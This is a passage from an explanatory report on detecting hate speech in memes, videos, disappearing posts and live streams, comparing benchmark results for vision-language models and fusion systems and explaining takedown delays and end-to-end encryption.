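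In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on the same principle as HateCheck. They designed 500 meme templates covering 25 rhetorical forms, including visual metaphor, disguised wording, sarcasm and counterspeech. They made ten versions of each template that differed only in the group mentioned, for 5,000 memes in total. Two experts labelled the templates independently and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

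The table gives macro-F1 on the Hateful Memes test set and on the 4,500 FBHM memes reserved for testing. Qwen-3 is an open VLM with 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Hateful Memes | FBHM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, zero-shot | 0.683 | 0.460 |
| Qwen-3, fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | 0.741 | 0.455 |
| The fine-tuned model with 32 examples in the prompt | 0.691 | 0.491 |
| The fine-tuned model with steering vectors | 0.760 | 0.745 |
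| GPT-4.1-mini, zero-shot | 0.700 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5-mini, zero-shot | 0.736 | 0.502 |

Two thirds of the FBHM test memes are hateful, so labeling them by coin toss would give a macro-F1 of about 0.49. GPT-5-mini scored only slightly higher, and its accuracy of 58.4% was below the 66.7% it would have reached by labeling every meme hateful.

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that models learn shortcuts from the standard datasets. This is plausible for the fine-tuned model, which gained nearly six points on Hateful Memes and nothing on FBHM. It explains less about why Qwen-3 did just as badly on FBHM without fine-tuning. FBHM's content was deliberately chosen to include forms that models handle poorly, and its labels may also be based on a different distinction between hateful and harmless than the models use by default.

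The steering vectors support the second explanation to some extent. A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's internal state without changing its weights. At each layer l, the program replaces the state hₗ with

hₗ + c · αₗ · vₗ

The vector vₗ gives the direction of the change, αₗ its size at that layer, and c its overall strength. The team learned v and α from 500 FBHM memes. The training rewarded the correct label and moved the model's answers towards those it gave when the prompt contained 32 labelled examples. The method trained about 131,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the model's total. Qwen-3's score rose to between 0.728 and 0.754, depending on its earlier fine-tuning. Two other open models gained less, with InternVL-3.5 reaching 0.519 to 0.566.

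The 500 training memes came from 50 templates that did not appear in the test, but they belonged to the same benchmark and followed the same labelling rules. The vectors may partly encode which forms are labelled hateful in FBHM, which would not help Qwen-3 detect forms missing from the benchmark. The method also requires access to a model's internal states, so a platform that rents a closed model can't use it.

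### Lettering, irony and counterspeech

Distorted lettering was the most common cause of false alarms for GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, and Qwen-3 when its prompt included examples. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the models recognised the name of a social group but misread the friendly words around it. Vision-language models can evidently miss words much as OCR software does. Steering reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

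The models also missed hate that referred to a group through numbers or symbols, stated the opposite of what it meant, or presented contempt as compassion. They wrongly flagged counterspeech because hostile words appeared next to a group's name. These explanations come from grouping similar errors, which is weaker evidence of the cause than an experiment that changed only the lettering, for example.

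Asking a model to explain its answers can reveal other problems. Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested four small or older models on 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, half of them hateful, and read the explanations the models gave for their wrong answers. Claude 3 Haiku and LLaVA-7B labelled a harmless meme hateful, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2-7B labelled a meme harmless when it put a caption about a family trip over a picture of a distressed immigrant family. Their explanations described a holiday or a joke and missed the cruelty of pairing that caption with that picture.

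Some correct answers also came with faulty explanations. LLaVA-7B correctly flagged a misogynistic meme but quoted a phrase that wasn't in it. A moderator relying on that explanation would look for evidence that didn't exist, and the person who posted the meme couldn't contest it. Including examples in the prompt could also make answers worse. LLaVA-7B recognised a photo of Nazi soldiers as part of a hateful meme when it had no examples, but described the same photo as harmless people from the past when the prompt included three unrelated memes.

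Chowdhury and colleagues do not report how often each type of error occurred, but their scores show that the models leaned towards labelling memes as harmless. The models caught between 32% and 57% of the hateful memes. GPT-4o mini caught the most in both settings. With examples in the prompt, it caught 57% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones, many of which the dataset's makers had designed to look hateful.

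### Adding the surrounding post

Some memes make sense only with the post they came in, so giving a VLM that post should help. Xing, Chai and colleagues tested this in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) with M3, a dataset of 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and the Chinese platform Weibo. They ran eight models on the memes, once without the posts and once with them. The table gives accuracy and the change in recall on hateful memes.

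| Model | Meme alone | Meme and post | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 53.7% | 53.7% | 100% → 100% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 13B | 66.5% | 59.5% | 98% → 45% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 76.7% | 77.1% | 58% → 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 76.2% | 74.8% | 76% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.3% | 86.5% | 91% → 88% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 86.8% | 86.0% | 83% → 87% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 85.5% | 80% → 89% |
| Gemini-3 | 67.0% | 73.4% | 42% → 60% |

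With the post included, accuracy fell for five models, rose for two and stayed the same for one that flagged every meme. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL lost a little accuracy but caught more hate, at lower precision, which fell from 94% to 84% for GPT-4o. A platform that puts recall first might well prefer to include the post. Gemini-3, released in November 2025 and the newest model in the test, gained the most accuracy from the post. The test therefore shows that many models use context badly, but not that context is useless.

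The way Xing and colleagues labelled the data may also affect the ranking. Three AI annotators labelled each meme, and the pipeline accepted the labels they agreed on. People reviewed the disputed cases, and three graduates later voted on the whole collection. But memes the AI annotators disagreed on were more likely to drop out, and context probably matters most for those memes. The pipeline also removed images without text, so M3 can't test how well a VLM detects hate in them.

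### Memes from other cultures

Gemini-3 had perfect precision on the Weibo memes but caught only 17% of the hateful ones, even when given the accompanying posts. Its overall recall was much higher, at 60%, so that figure alone doesn't show how poorly it did on this mostly Chinese content.

Arabic memes show a similar pattern. *AHA-Memes* compares several designs on 1,000 test memes, about a third of them hateful.

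| System | Macro-F1 | Recall on hateful memes |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only, fine-tuned Arabic text model | 0.709 | 0.596 |
| Picture only, fine-tuned image model | 0.657 | 0.513 |
| Late fusion of a text and an image model | 0.730 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned | 0.768 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, zero-shot | 0.643 | 0.318 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro, zero-shot | 0.711 | 0.457 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 0.628 | 0.282 |
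| Gemini-3.5-flash, zero-shot | 0.499 | 0.104 |

An Arabic text model given only the text that OCR extracted from the memes did about as well overall as Gemini-2.5-pro and caught more hateful memes. Local training data mattered more than access to the picture. Gemini-2.5-pro usually read the dialect correctly and recognised the meme format, but it classified sectarian or misogynistic attacks as humour, an error that better OCR would not fix.

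The language of the prompt can also affect performance, so translating a policy may change how a model applies it. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026), GPT-4o mini's F1 on Arabic memes fell from 0.66 with English instructions to 0.32 with Arabic ones. Adding one example to the Arabic prompt raised it to 0.72. Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 0.76 with either language.

People from different countries also disagree about what is hateful. *AHA-Memes* cites a study in which annotators from five countries agreed on 74% of labels, while American and Indian annotators agreed on only 67%. Training on one country's labels could therefore improve a benchmark score while making the detector worse for users elsewhere. FBHM is entirely in English, so it can't be used to test this.

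None of these meme tests included the strongest models of late 2026. Most used small models or models from 2024 and 2025, and even Gemini-3.5-flash is a lighter model built for speed. The strongest models may do considerably better, especially at interpreting irony and surrounding posts. The low recall of GPT-5 and Gemini-3 is still a reason to test each new model in every language a platform serves.

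### Aligning the parts of a video

Video adds a timing problem because the hateful part may be brief. A hateful sentence may accompany one picture for five seconds, while the rest of the video is harmless. In a 144-second video, about the average length in the HateMM dataset, those five seconds are 3.5% of the running time. Averaging over the whole video therefore weakens the signal, as averaging over a sound clip does for a single word.

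Zhang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CLARA*, reduce this problem by dividing the video into sentences:

1. Whisper transcribes the speech and records when each sentence starts and ends.
2. The program cuts the video at those times. It adds pauses of up to a second to a neighbouring clip and keeps longer silences as separate clips.
3. It takes 40 frames from the whole video, gives longer clips more of them, and runs OCR on each frame.
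4. Encoders turn the words, sound and frames of each clip into vectors, and a further network merges them into one vector per clip.
5. A transformer processes the clips in order, together with an assessment of the whole video written by a VLM, and a final layer classifies the video.

Each clip therefore contains what viewers saw, heard and read at the same moment, and the transformer can connect a remark with something that happened earlier. Replacing the transformer with a simple average of the clips lowered macro-F1 on HateMM from 0.872 to 0.788.

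MM-HSD takes one frame per second, up to 100 frames, rather than using sentence clips, and reads the on-screen text with OCR. Captions usually stay on screen for several seconds, so the model discards near-duplicate text and joins overlapping fragments. It then uses cross-modal attention, guided by the on-screen text, to select relevant parts of the transcript, sound and frames, and combines the result with separate analyses of all four inputs.

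### What each part of a video adds

HateMM contains 1,083 videos, 431 of them hateful, from BitChute, a video site with little moderation. Céspedes-Sarrias and colleagues tested MM-HSD with different sets of inputs.

| Inputs | Macro-F1 | Recall on hateful videos |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Sound | 0.778 | 0.746 |
| Frames | 0.751 | 0.679 |
| On-screen text | 0.594 | 0.381 |
| All except the transcript | 0.815 | 0.775 |
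| All except sound | 0.834 | 0.816 |
| All except frames | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| All except on-screen text | 0.845 | 0.829 |
| All four | 0.874 | 0.857 |

The transcript alone did as well as the other three inputs together. Adding those three to the transcript raised macro-F1 by about six points. Precision on hateful videos rose from 0.765 to 0.849, a larger gain than in recall, so much of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. The test set had only about 155 videos, so the gain in recall amounts to two or three more hateful videos caught.

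On-screen text scored poorly alone because many videos have none, but it still helped when combined with the other inputs. The score for sound doesn't isolate tone, because the sound encoder also receives the spoken words. HateMM collected its videos by searching for hate-related terms, which probably favours hate that a transcript can capture.

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader comparison, testing many systems under the same conditions on HateMM, the Chinese and English halves of MultiHateClip, and DeHate, a collection of 6,688 videos from BitChute and TikTok. MultiHateClip's Chinese videos come from Bilibili and its English ones from YouTube. The team counted MultiHateClip's offensive videos as hateful. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

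| System | HateMM | MultiHateClip, Chinese | MultiHateClip, English | DeHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, BERT | 0.709 | 0.635 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
| Frames only, ViT | 0.699 | 0.553 | 0.438 | 0.542 |
| Sound only, wav2vec | 0.678 | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.407 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, prompted | 0.727 | 0.597 | 0.588 | 0.595 |
| MM-HSD | 0.833 | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.626 |
| CLARA | 0.872 | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.659 |
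| CLARA without text | 0.707 | 0.653 | 0.468 | 0.532 |
| CLARA without frames | 0.739 | 0.672 | 0.581 | 0.510 |
| CLARA without sound | 0.735 | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.557 |

A system that never flagged anything would score about 0.40 on the last three datasets, so the sound-only classifier learned almost nothing useful there. CLARA beat every other system, but its score on DeHate was still low. High scores on HateMM are poor evidence of how well a detector will work on TikTok.

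When an input is removed, scores seem to fall by more than that input alone contributes. CLARA scored 0.735 on HateMM without sound, although it still had text and frames, while MM-HSD reached 0.816 from the transcript alone. One reason may be that MM-HSD's text encoder, unlike CLARA's, had already been trained on a large collection of toxic comments. CLARA's design may also depend on having all three inputs. These removal tests, called ablations, show how much one particular system depends on an input, and another system may depend on it less.

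Video datasets shrink as platforms delete content. MultiHateClip originally had 1,000 Chinese videos, but *Training-Free and Interpretable Hateful Video Detection via Multi-stage Adversarial Reasoning* (2026) used 959 because Bilibili had removed some, and Zhang and colleagues used 906. Published scores on the same dataset can therefore come from somewhat different sets of videos.

Finding the hateful moment in a video is harder than labelling the whole video, but it would save moderators from watching everything. In *Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* (2026), asking a model directly for a score gave an AUC of 0.565, little better than chance. Adding a step to establish the context first raised the AUC to 0.658. This gain is useful, but the result is still far too low for a platform to cut out hateful passages automatically.

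### Why the same fusion can fail on memes

Koushik and colleagues tried similar fusion methods on videos and memes. Joining the vectors from a hate-speech text encoder, a sound encoder and CLIP's image encoder gave 85.4% accuracy on the HateMM videos. Joining the vectors from the same text and image encoders gave 61.7% accuracy on Hateful Memes, where about half of the memes are hateful.

The difference makes sense if fusion mostly adds up the evidence from each input. In many HateMM videos, at least one input is openly hateful, such as a spoken slur or a hateful slogan on the screen, and the other inputs may repeat the message. Strong evidence from any one input can push the total over the threshold. Neither the text nor the image of the skunk meme contains such evidence, so their total would stay low.

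Koushik and colleagues' best model using cross-modal attention had an AUC of 0.628, far below Hate-CLIPper's 0.858. Cross-modal attention allows a model to combine text and image, but the model still has to learn which interactions between them matter, and the dataset has only 8,500 training memes. Hate-CLIPper probably has a large advantage because it starts from image and text encoders already trained to relate pictures to words.

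Simple fusion can still help on some meme collections. In *AHA-Memes*, late fusion beat the best text model by about two points. Those memes came from social media, without specially made harmless versions, and many have openly hateful captions. On an ordinary platform, the result would depend on how many hateful memes are hateful only when their text and image are combined.

The improvement on video is also smaller than Koushik and colleagues report. They report a gain of 9.9 points in macro-F1 over the original HateMM system, but the score they give for that system, 0.749, seems to be its F1 on hateful videos only. Céspedes-Sarrias and colleagues list its macro-F1 as 0.790, which reduces the gain to 5.8 points. Some of that gain came from better transcripts, because Koushik and colleagues had replaced an older speech recogniser with Whisper.

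### When an input is missing

Forty-eight of the HateMM videos have no sound. Koushik and colleagues replaced the missing audio with a vector of zeros, which lets the program run but doesn't restore the evidence. For example, a detector might add the scores for words and pictures and flag any video whose total is above 1. A hateful video with 0.8 for words and 0.5 for pictures would total 1.3 and be flagged. Without sound or a transcript, the same video would score only 0.5, and the detector would miss it.

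The team's examples fit this pattern. Both main models missed a video that displayed hateful symbols throughout but had no usable text. They also missed a cartoon whose soundtrack repeated a slur, because the recording contained only part of the word. When given only the images, one of these models wrongly flagged a video of a police officer restraining someone.

A detector can handle missing inputs better if they are flagged as missing. Vydana's *Multimodal Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection* adds a flag for each input and gives more weight to those that remain. In the example, this would stop the empty soundtrack from counting as evidence that the video is harmless. Vydana says that the system still performs well when inputs are missing, but reports scores only for complete videos and for separate models that each use one input. These scores don't show how a detector trained on combined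 inputs performs when a video has no sound. Most ablations have the same limitation, because they test a model that was trained without sound and has had a chance to adapt.

A misleading input can hurt a model's performance more than a missing one. In another of the team's designs, which used attention, removing the pictures raised macro-F1 from 0.821 to 0.831, apparently because harmless pictures had led the model to miss hateful speech in some videos.

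### Accuracy and cost per item

Guo and colleagues report that GatedCLIP processes more than 100 memes a second on one graphics processor. At that speed, about a dozen processors could check 100 million images a day. But GatedCLIP's AUC of 0.66 means it ranks a harmless meme above a hateful one about a third of the time, at least on this difficult test. Using it to choose which memes a better model examines would save money, but many hateful memes would never reach the better model.

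A VLM needs more computation for each item, and adding examples to the prompt multiplies the amount. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter model needs 756 tokens to judge a meme with instructions alone and 21,268 with 32 example memes. Memory use rises from about 7 to 17 gigabytes. For Qwen-3, the extra 20,500 tokens raised macro-F1 on FBHM by less than four points. Steering vectors raised it far more with no extra tokens, but people first had to design and label suitable training memes.

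Video requires even more computation. CLARA's VLM processes 20 frames twice, once to describe the video and once to classify it. If each frame needs 576 tokens, each video needs about 23,000 visual tokens, roughly thirty times the total for one meme. Published speeds can leave out such computation. MM-HSD's final classifier took only 0.06 seconds for 155 videos, but that time excludes speech recognition, OCR and three encoders with a combined 510 million parameters.

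Platforms that spend more on each item still face a trade-off between missed hate and false alarms. If a VLM flags few memes, a platform could lower its threshold to catch more hateful Arabic or Chinese ones, but it would probably also remove more counterspeech. For memes, a few thousand labels from the communities concerned may be a better investment than a larger model. The 5,000 labelled memes in *AHA-Memes* cost about $4,000, and fine-tuning Qwen3-VL on 3,500 of them raised its recall from 0.318 to 0.656.

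## How disappearing posts and live streams shorten the time to act

A story is a post that disappears after a set time, usually 24 hours. While it is up, the service can normally read it, so the detectors described so far can check it, and they will make the same mistakes as on a permanent post. An automated check can finish within seconds, long before the story expires, but people need much longer. A user has to notice the story and report it, a moderator may need to review it, the person who posted it may appeal, and researchers may want to study it months later. Once the story has expired, they all depend on somebody having kept a copy.

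A timer alone doesn't stop the service from reading a message before it disappears. End-to-end encryption does, however long the message stays in the chat. Some chats use both, so the classifier never receives the message and the timer also deletes the recipient's evidence.

### Who holds the content, and for how long

| Format | How long people can see it | Can the service read it? | Evidence for a later report |
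|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Usually 24 hours | Normally yes | The story until it expires, then any copy on the server |
| View-once photo or video | One viewing | Only without end-to-end encryption | Any copy on the server, or a recording of the recipient's screen |
| Timed chat | Until the timer runs out | Only without end-to-end encryption | Messages that have not expired, or a copy |
| Live audio room | While people are speaking | Normally yes | A recording, if anyone made one |
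| Live video | During the broadcast, or longer if the host saves it | Normally yes, except on encrypted calls | A recording, if anyone made one |

Content can vanish from the screen before the company deletes it. *Experimental Analysis of Popular Smartphone Apps Offering Anonymity, Ephemerality, and End-to-End Encryption* (2015) found that Snapchat's servers were still sending old messages to the app after they had supposedly disappeared. This finding is too old to describe Snapchat today, but it shows that users can't tell from their screens what a company still holds. On Instagram, a story that a user adds to their profile's "highlights" stays visible past the usual 24 hours, until the user removes it.

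The server copy matters most after a user reports a post. If a user reports a story in its last hour and the service deletes it on schedule, the moderator has no original to review. The reporter's screenshot is weaker evidence because people can edit screenshots. A live audio room may leave nothing to screenshot, and without a recording the moderator has only people's accounts of what was said.

### How quickly the views add up

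Suppose that the rate of new views halves every h hours and that the post expires after T hours. The share of its views that have already happened t hours after posting is

V(t) = (1 − 2^(−t/h)) / (1 − 2^(−T/h))

The numerator is proportional to the views in the first t hours, and the denominator to the views over the post's whole life. If a 24-hour story's view rate halves every 4 hours, a story removed after 6 hours has already received (1 − 0.354) / (1 − 0.016), or about 66%, of the views it would have received in 24 hours.

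| Removal after | Views already gone, h = 4 | Views already gone, h = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8% | 4% |
| 1 hour | 16% | 9% |
| 6 hours | 66% | 44% |
| 12 hours | 89% | 72% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 100% |

The 4-hour figure is invented, but the 9-hour figure has some basis in data. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goga, McCoy and Lauinger, 2023) examined more than two million Facebook posts from American news sources around the Capitol riot of January 2021, and found that 90% of engagement came within 30 hours of posting. If engagement falls exponentially, its rate halves about every 9 hours. These were permanent posts by news outlets, and engagement isn't the same as views, so disappearing stories may well follow a different curve.

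A fast system can prevent more harm than a slower, more accurate one. If a system catches a share r of hateful stories and removes them after t hours, it prevents r · (1 − V(t)) of their views, assuming the stories it catches have typical audiences. With h = 4, a system that catches 80% but waits six hours for a moderator prevents 27% of the views. A system that catches 50% but removes them after 30 minutes prevents 46%.

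### How fast platforms remove hate speech

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to record their moderation decisions in a public database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the 2024 records to estimate how long illegal posts stayed up before removal. The expected delay was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Hate speech stayed up for about 10 days on TikTok and 12 on YouTube. The team calls its platform estimates optimistic because the fitted curve gives little weight to the longest delays.

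Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a median time of one minute to act on hate speech on Snapchat in the second half of 2025. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Truong and colleagues, because Snap measures from when it detects a violation or receives a report, whereas they measure from when the user posts. Several platforms report reacting to notifications within a day, so the team concludes that much of the delay comes before anyone has noticed the post. The team also looked at a different set of cases, removals that platforms labelled as illegal content. These make up fewer than 1% of the decisions in the EU database, and the team had only 2,142 of them from Snapchat.

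Neither figure shows how well Snapchat handles hateful stories. A delay of 136 days can hardly describe posts that vanish after one day. If nobody detects or reports a hateful story before it expires, Snap never removes it, so it isn't counted in either average. Removal times for short-lived posts can look excellent partly because they leave out the posts that expired before anyone acted.

Snap's figures show that it relies mostly on users to find hate speech. Only 6,892 of its 342,439 enforcement actions against hate speech, or 2%, began with automated detection, compared with 91% for terrorism and violent extremism. A hateful story therefore usually stays up at least until a viewer reports it, and if the only viewers are friends who share the author's opinions, perhaps nobody will.

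The later steps can take longer than the story lasts. Snap promises to respond within 48 hours to trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports get priority under the DSA. In an exchange published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU website, Snap said that the limit is for complex cases and that its median response time is much lower. Appeals against account locks for hate speech took a median of one day. Snap reversed only 51 of 2,641 such locks, but by the time a user wins an appeal after a day, any story posted just before the lock would already have expired.

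To estimate the effect of faster removal, Truong and colleagues simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts that reshare posts. At each step, the program removed an illegal post with probability 1 − e^(−1/τ), where τ is the expected delay. The number of times users saw illegal posts fell by at least 95% when τ was below nine hours, but by only about 60% when τ was one day. The simulation assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as others and that users can reshare a post until the platform removes it. It therefore fits ordinary posts better than stories, which disappear automatically.

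### Live-streamed attacks

Live streams give a platform the least time to act, and the best-documented cases are attacks motivated by hate. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. According to Facebook's account, given in Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, the broadcast lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 live views. The first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook gave priority to reports about videos that were still live, but did so for recently ended ones only if the user reported a suicide. This user had chosen another reason, so the report went through a slower procedure. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police. By then it had about 4,000 views, at least 95% of them after the broadcast.

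Facebook's automatic systems missed the stream. According to Rosen, they needed thousands of training examples, and such attacks are rare. He also warned that flagging everything that looked similar would send reviewers thousands of video game streams, and they might then miss a real attack. Current vision-language models need far fewer examples, but running one on every stream would be expensive. At one frame per second and 576 visual tokens per frame, an hour of one stream comes to about two million tokens.

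Most of the spread came from copies. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies at upload by matching them to fingerprints of the known video, and removed about 300,000 more after users had posted them. About a fifth of the copies it found had therefore passed the upload check. Some users edited the video to avoid detection, while others filmed a television or computer screen. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack to catch those whose picture had changed too much for visual matching.

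Twitch reacted much faster in May 2022, when a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. His stream ran for 24 minutes, mostly while he was driving there, and The Root reports that Twitch cut it about two minutes after he first shot someone. Fewer than 30 people seem to have watched, but one viewer with a screen recorder can be enough to make a permanent copy. Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022) notes that screenshots still circulated.

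In May 2026, two teenagers killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego while on a Signal video call with one user, according to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*. That user appears to have pointed a second phone's camera at the screen to show the call to someone on Discord. There was no public broadcast for a platform to cut, and Signal could not check the video because its calls are end-to-end encrypted. At least three people watched. One urged another to get the police called, but the reply came five minutes later, after the attack had ended.

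A recording then spread online. The next morning the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), through which technology companies share fingerprints of terrorist material, activated its emergency procedure. GIFCT (2026) reports that members added about 110 visually distinct items in under two days. In August prosecutors in North Carolina charged a 17-year-old with aiding and abetting the murders, alleging that she recorded the stream and published the attackers' manifesto (Johnson, 2026, *Teen who recorded San Diego mosque shooting livestream has been charged*).

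Such emergencies are now frequent. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists ten activations in 2026 for content made by attackers, six of them between 14 September and 21 October. The latest came after a student in Kuching, Malaysia, allegedly attacked a teacher with an axe while streaming from a phone strapped to his forehead, according to IBTimes UK's *Malaysia Student Allegedly Livestreamed Axe Attack on Teacher* (2026). The category includes recorded as well as live material, and the attacker's motive need not be hatred of a group. GIFCT changed its categories in September 2025, so comparison with earlier years is difficult.

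Copies of a livestream can spread widely when the attack isn't clearly terrorism or violent extremism. *Indiana livestreamed shooting proliferates on X and Facebook*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes a shooting with no clear ideological motive. ISD researchers found more than 40 versions of the video on the two platforms within two days, with over nine million views in total and no warning labels. They could not tell whether GIFCT had activated its procedure for terrorist and violent extremist attacks.

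### What disappears from research and training data

Posts meant to be permanent also disappear, which shrinks the datasets used to train and test classifiers. Researchers have often shared tweets as lists of identification numbers, so anyone who reuses a list can download only the tweets that still exist. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) tracked all the tweets posted in particular seconds and found that 6.1% were gone after one day, 10.8% after ten days and about half after ten years.

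Platforms delete hate speech because it is hateful, so the losses are not random and a researcher cannot make up for them simply by collecting more posts. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 collected posts are hateful, and that 40% of these later disappear, compared with 10% of the rest. That leaves 300 hateful posts among 8,850, so the hateful share falls from 5% to 3.4%. The remaining hateful posts are also unusual, because they include many that moderators and earlier classifiers missed. A model trained on them has fewer blatant examples to learn from, although the coded ones that remain may be useful.

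Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017) found that, across 30 collections of tweets about particular events, an average of 80% of the tweets were still available and the remaining text was largely representative of the original. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) objects that some of these events, such as the Super Bowl, were uncontroversial and so less likely to attract tweets that broke Twitter's rules. It also cites research in which Twitter, after changing its hate speech policies, removed 44% of the content it had earlier censored but not deleted. The objection seems right for hate speech datasets, since the posts of most interest are the ones platforms try to remove.

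For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used an artificial account to save every post that TikTok recommended to it around the 2025 German election, then checked later which posts were still available. Between 18% and 23% were gone within weeks, and at least a third of the missing posts had already reached or very nearly reached 100,000 plays. At the last check, 54% of political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. The study did not classify posts as hateful or harmless, and many of the missing ones had become private or otherwise unavailable for unknown reasons. The results are indirect evidence that controversial posts disappear faster, and political posts made up only about a tenth of the sample.

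Stories and live streams are largely missing from such datasets from the start. TikTok can take 48 hours to add a new video to its research interface, and Meta's tools take at least a day. By then a story has expired. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that researchers cannot retrieve any of this content through either company's official tools, including Instagram stories that users have kept as highlights. They inferred this from the delays and did not test it by collecting stories.

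There are very few direct measurements of hate in short-lived content. Snap estimates that hate speech accounted for 0.00018% of Snap and Story views in the second half of 2025, or about one view in 556,000. The company applied its own rules and counted private Snaps together with stories. A low share of views could still mean many incidents on a service of that size. The data from a month of *Call of Duty* voice chat, described earlier, are another source, but they cover toxicity in general. No comparable data are available for timed chats, so nobody outside the companies can say whether people post more hate when they expect it to vanish.

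### Checks, delays and copies

A platform can check a story before publishing it, so that nobody sees the hateful ones the classifier catches. But hateful stories are rare, so the check can stop far more harmless stories than hateful ones. Suppose one story in 100,000 is hateful, and the check catches 80% of these but also stops 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million stories, it would stop 80 hateful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. If moderators needed six hours to clear the harmless stories, many would be out of date when they appeared. Truong and colleagues suggest showing doubtful posts to fewer people during the review, which would do less damage when the classifier is wrong. Checking private messages before delivery intrudes more on privacy, because software would have to examine everyone's conversations to find a few hateful messages.

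Platforms could delay live streams, as some television broadcasters do. After the Buffalo attack, New York's attorney general proposed a delay for unverified streamers, and FIRE, an American free speech group, objected. A two-minute delay might have kept viewers from seeing the Buffalo shooting, but only if Twitch could have detected it without their help. If a platform relies on viewers' reports, the delay postpones those reports by the same two minutes. Rosen rejected a delay for Facebook partly because it would postpone both reports and calls to the emergency services. He added that it would not solve the problem of checking millions of broadcasts a day. As in voice chat, a delay would also make conversation awkward, and exempting verified users would pressure people to give up their anonymity.

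Keeping a short record would help with reports about speech and disappearing messages. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) proposes that a service continually save the most recent part of a conversation, such as the last 30 seconds of a voice chat or the last ten messages, so it can confirm who said what when someone files a report. A short window protects privacy better, but a target who takes a minute to find the report button may lose the evidence. Police may also be able to obtain a recording that a service has preserved. Discord kept information about the San Diego attack and gave it to investigators.

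The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers who study risks to society a legal route to some of this content. Article 40(12) requires very large platforms to give them access to "publicly accessible" data. The law doesn't define that phrase, so each platform has decided what to include. By January 2026 the European Commission had fined X €120 million for not giving researchers enough access, and had preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach too. Better enforcement would help with stories only if researchers could retrieve them within 24 hours or the platform kept copies.

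Either option would conflict with rules that protect users. Meta and TikTok require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available, and TikTok requires them to refresh their data at least every 30 days. This lets people withdraw posts they regret, but it removes deleted hate speech from the research record. Some researchers save stories themselves. *Preserving the Ephemeral* (2024) describes a browser plugin that archives Instagram stories, and its developers were still only considering tools to anonymise them. People whose stories are archived may have chosen that format because it disappears after a day.

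As a less intrusive option, Truong and colleagues want platforms to add to the EU database when they detected each post and how widely it had spread. Researchers could then calculate how many views came before detection and how many during review, without keeping a copy of the post.

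## What end-to-end encryption hides and what can be done without reading messages

A service has a few hours to check a story before it expires, but its servers can never read a message sent under end-to-end encryption (E2EE). They carry ciphertext, which looks like random data, and the service has no key to recover the plaintext, the readable content. A classifier on the server will therefore miss even a correctly spelled slur that any keyword list would otherwise catch. Methods that leave the encryption intact either rely on a person in the chat to pass the message on or use information that the encryption doesn't cover.

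### How a message stays unreadable in transit

Messaging apps differ in the details, but a one-to-one message goes through roughly these steps:

1. Each phone creates a private key, which never leaves it, and a matching public key, which it uploads to the server.
2. The sender's phone downloads the recipient's public key and combines it with its own private key to compute a shared secret. The recipient's phone computes the same secret from its own private key and the sender's public key.
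3. The sender's phone derives a message key from the secret, encrypts the text and uploads the ciphertext with a delivery address.
4. The server reads the address and forwards the ciphertext.
5. The recipient's phone derives the same message key, checks that nobody has altered the ciphertext and decrypts it.

Step 2 gives the phones a shared secret that the server doesn't know, even though the server carries everything they exchange. An example with small numbers shows how. Everyone, including the server, knows the numbers 5 and 23. The sender's private key is 7, and the public key is the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23, which is 17. The recipient's private key is 3, and the public key is the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. The sender computes 10⁷ and the recipient computes 17³. Both leave a remainder of 14 when divided by 23, and this is the shared secret. The server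 has seen 17 and 10 but not 7, 3 or 14. It could try every private key with numbers this small, so real apps use calculations for which that would take far too long.

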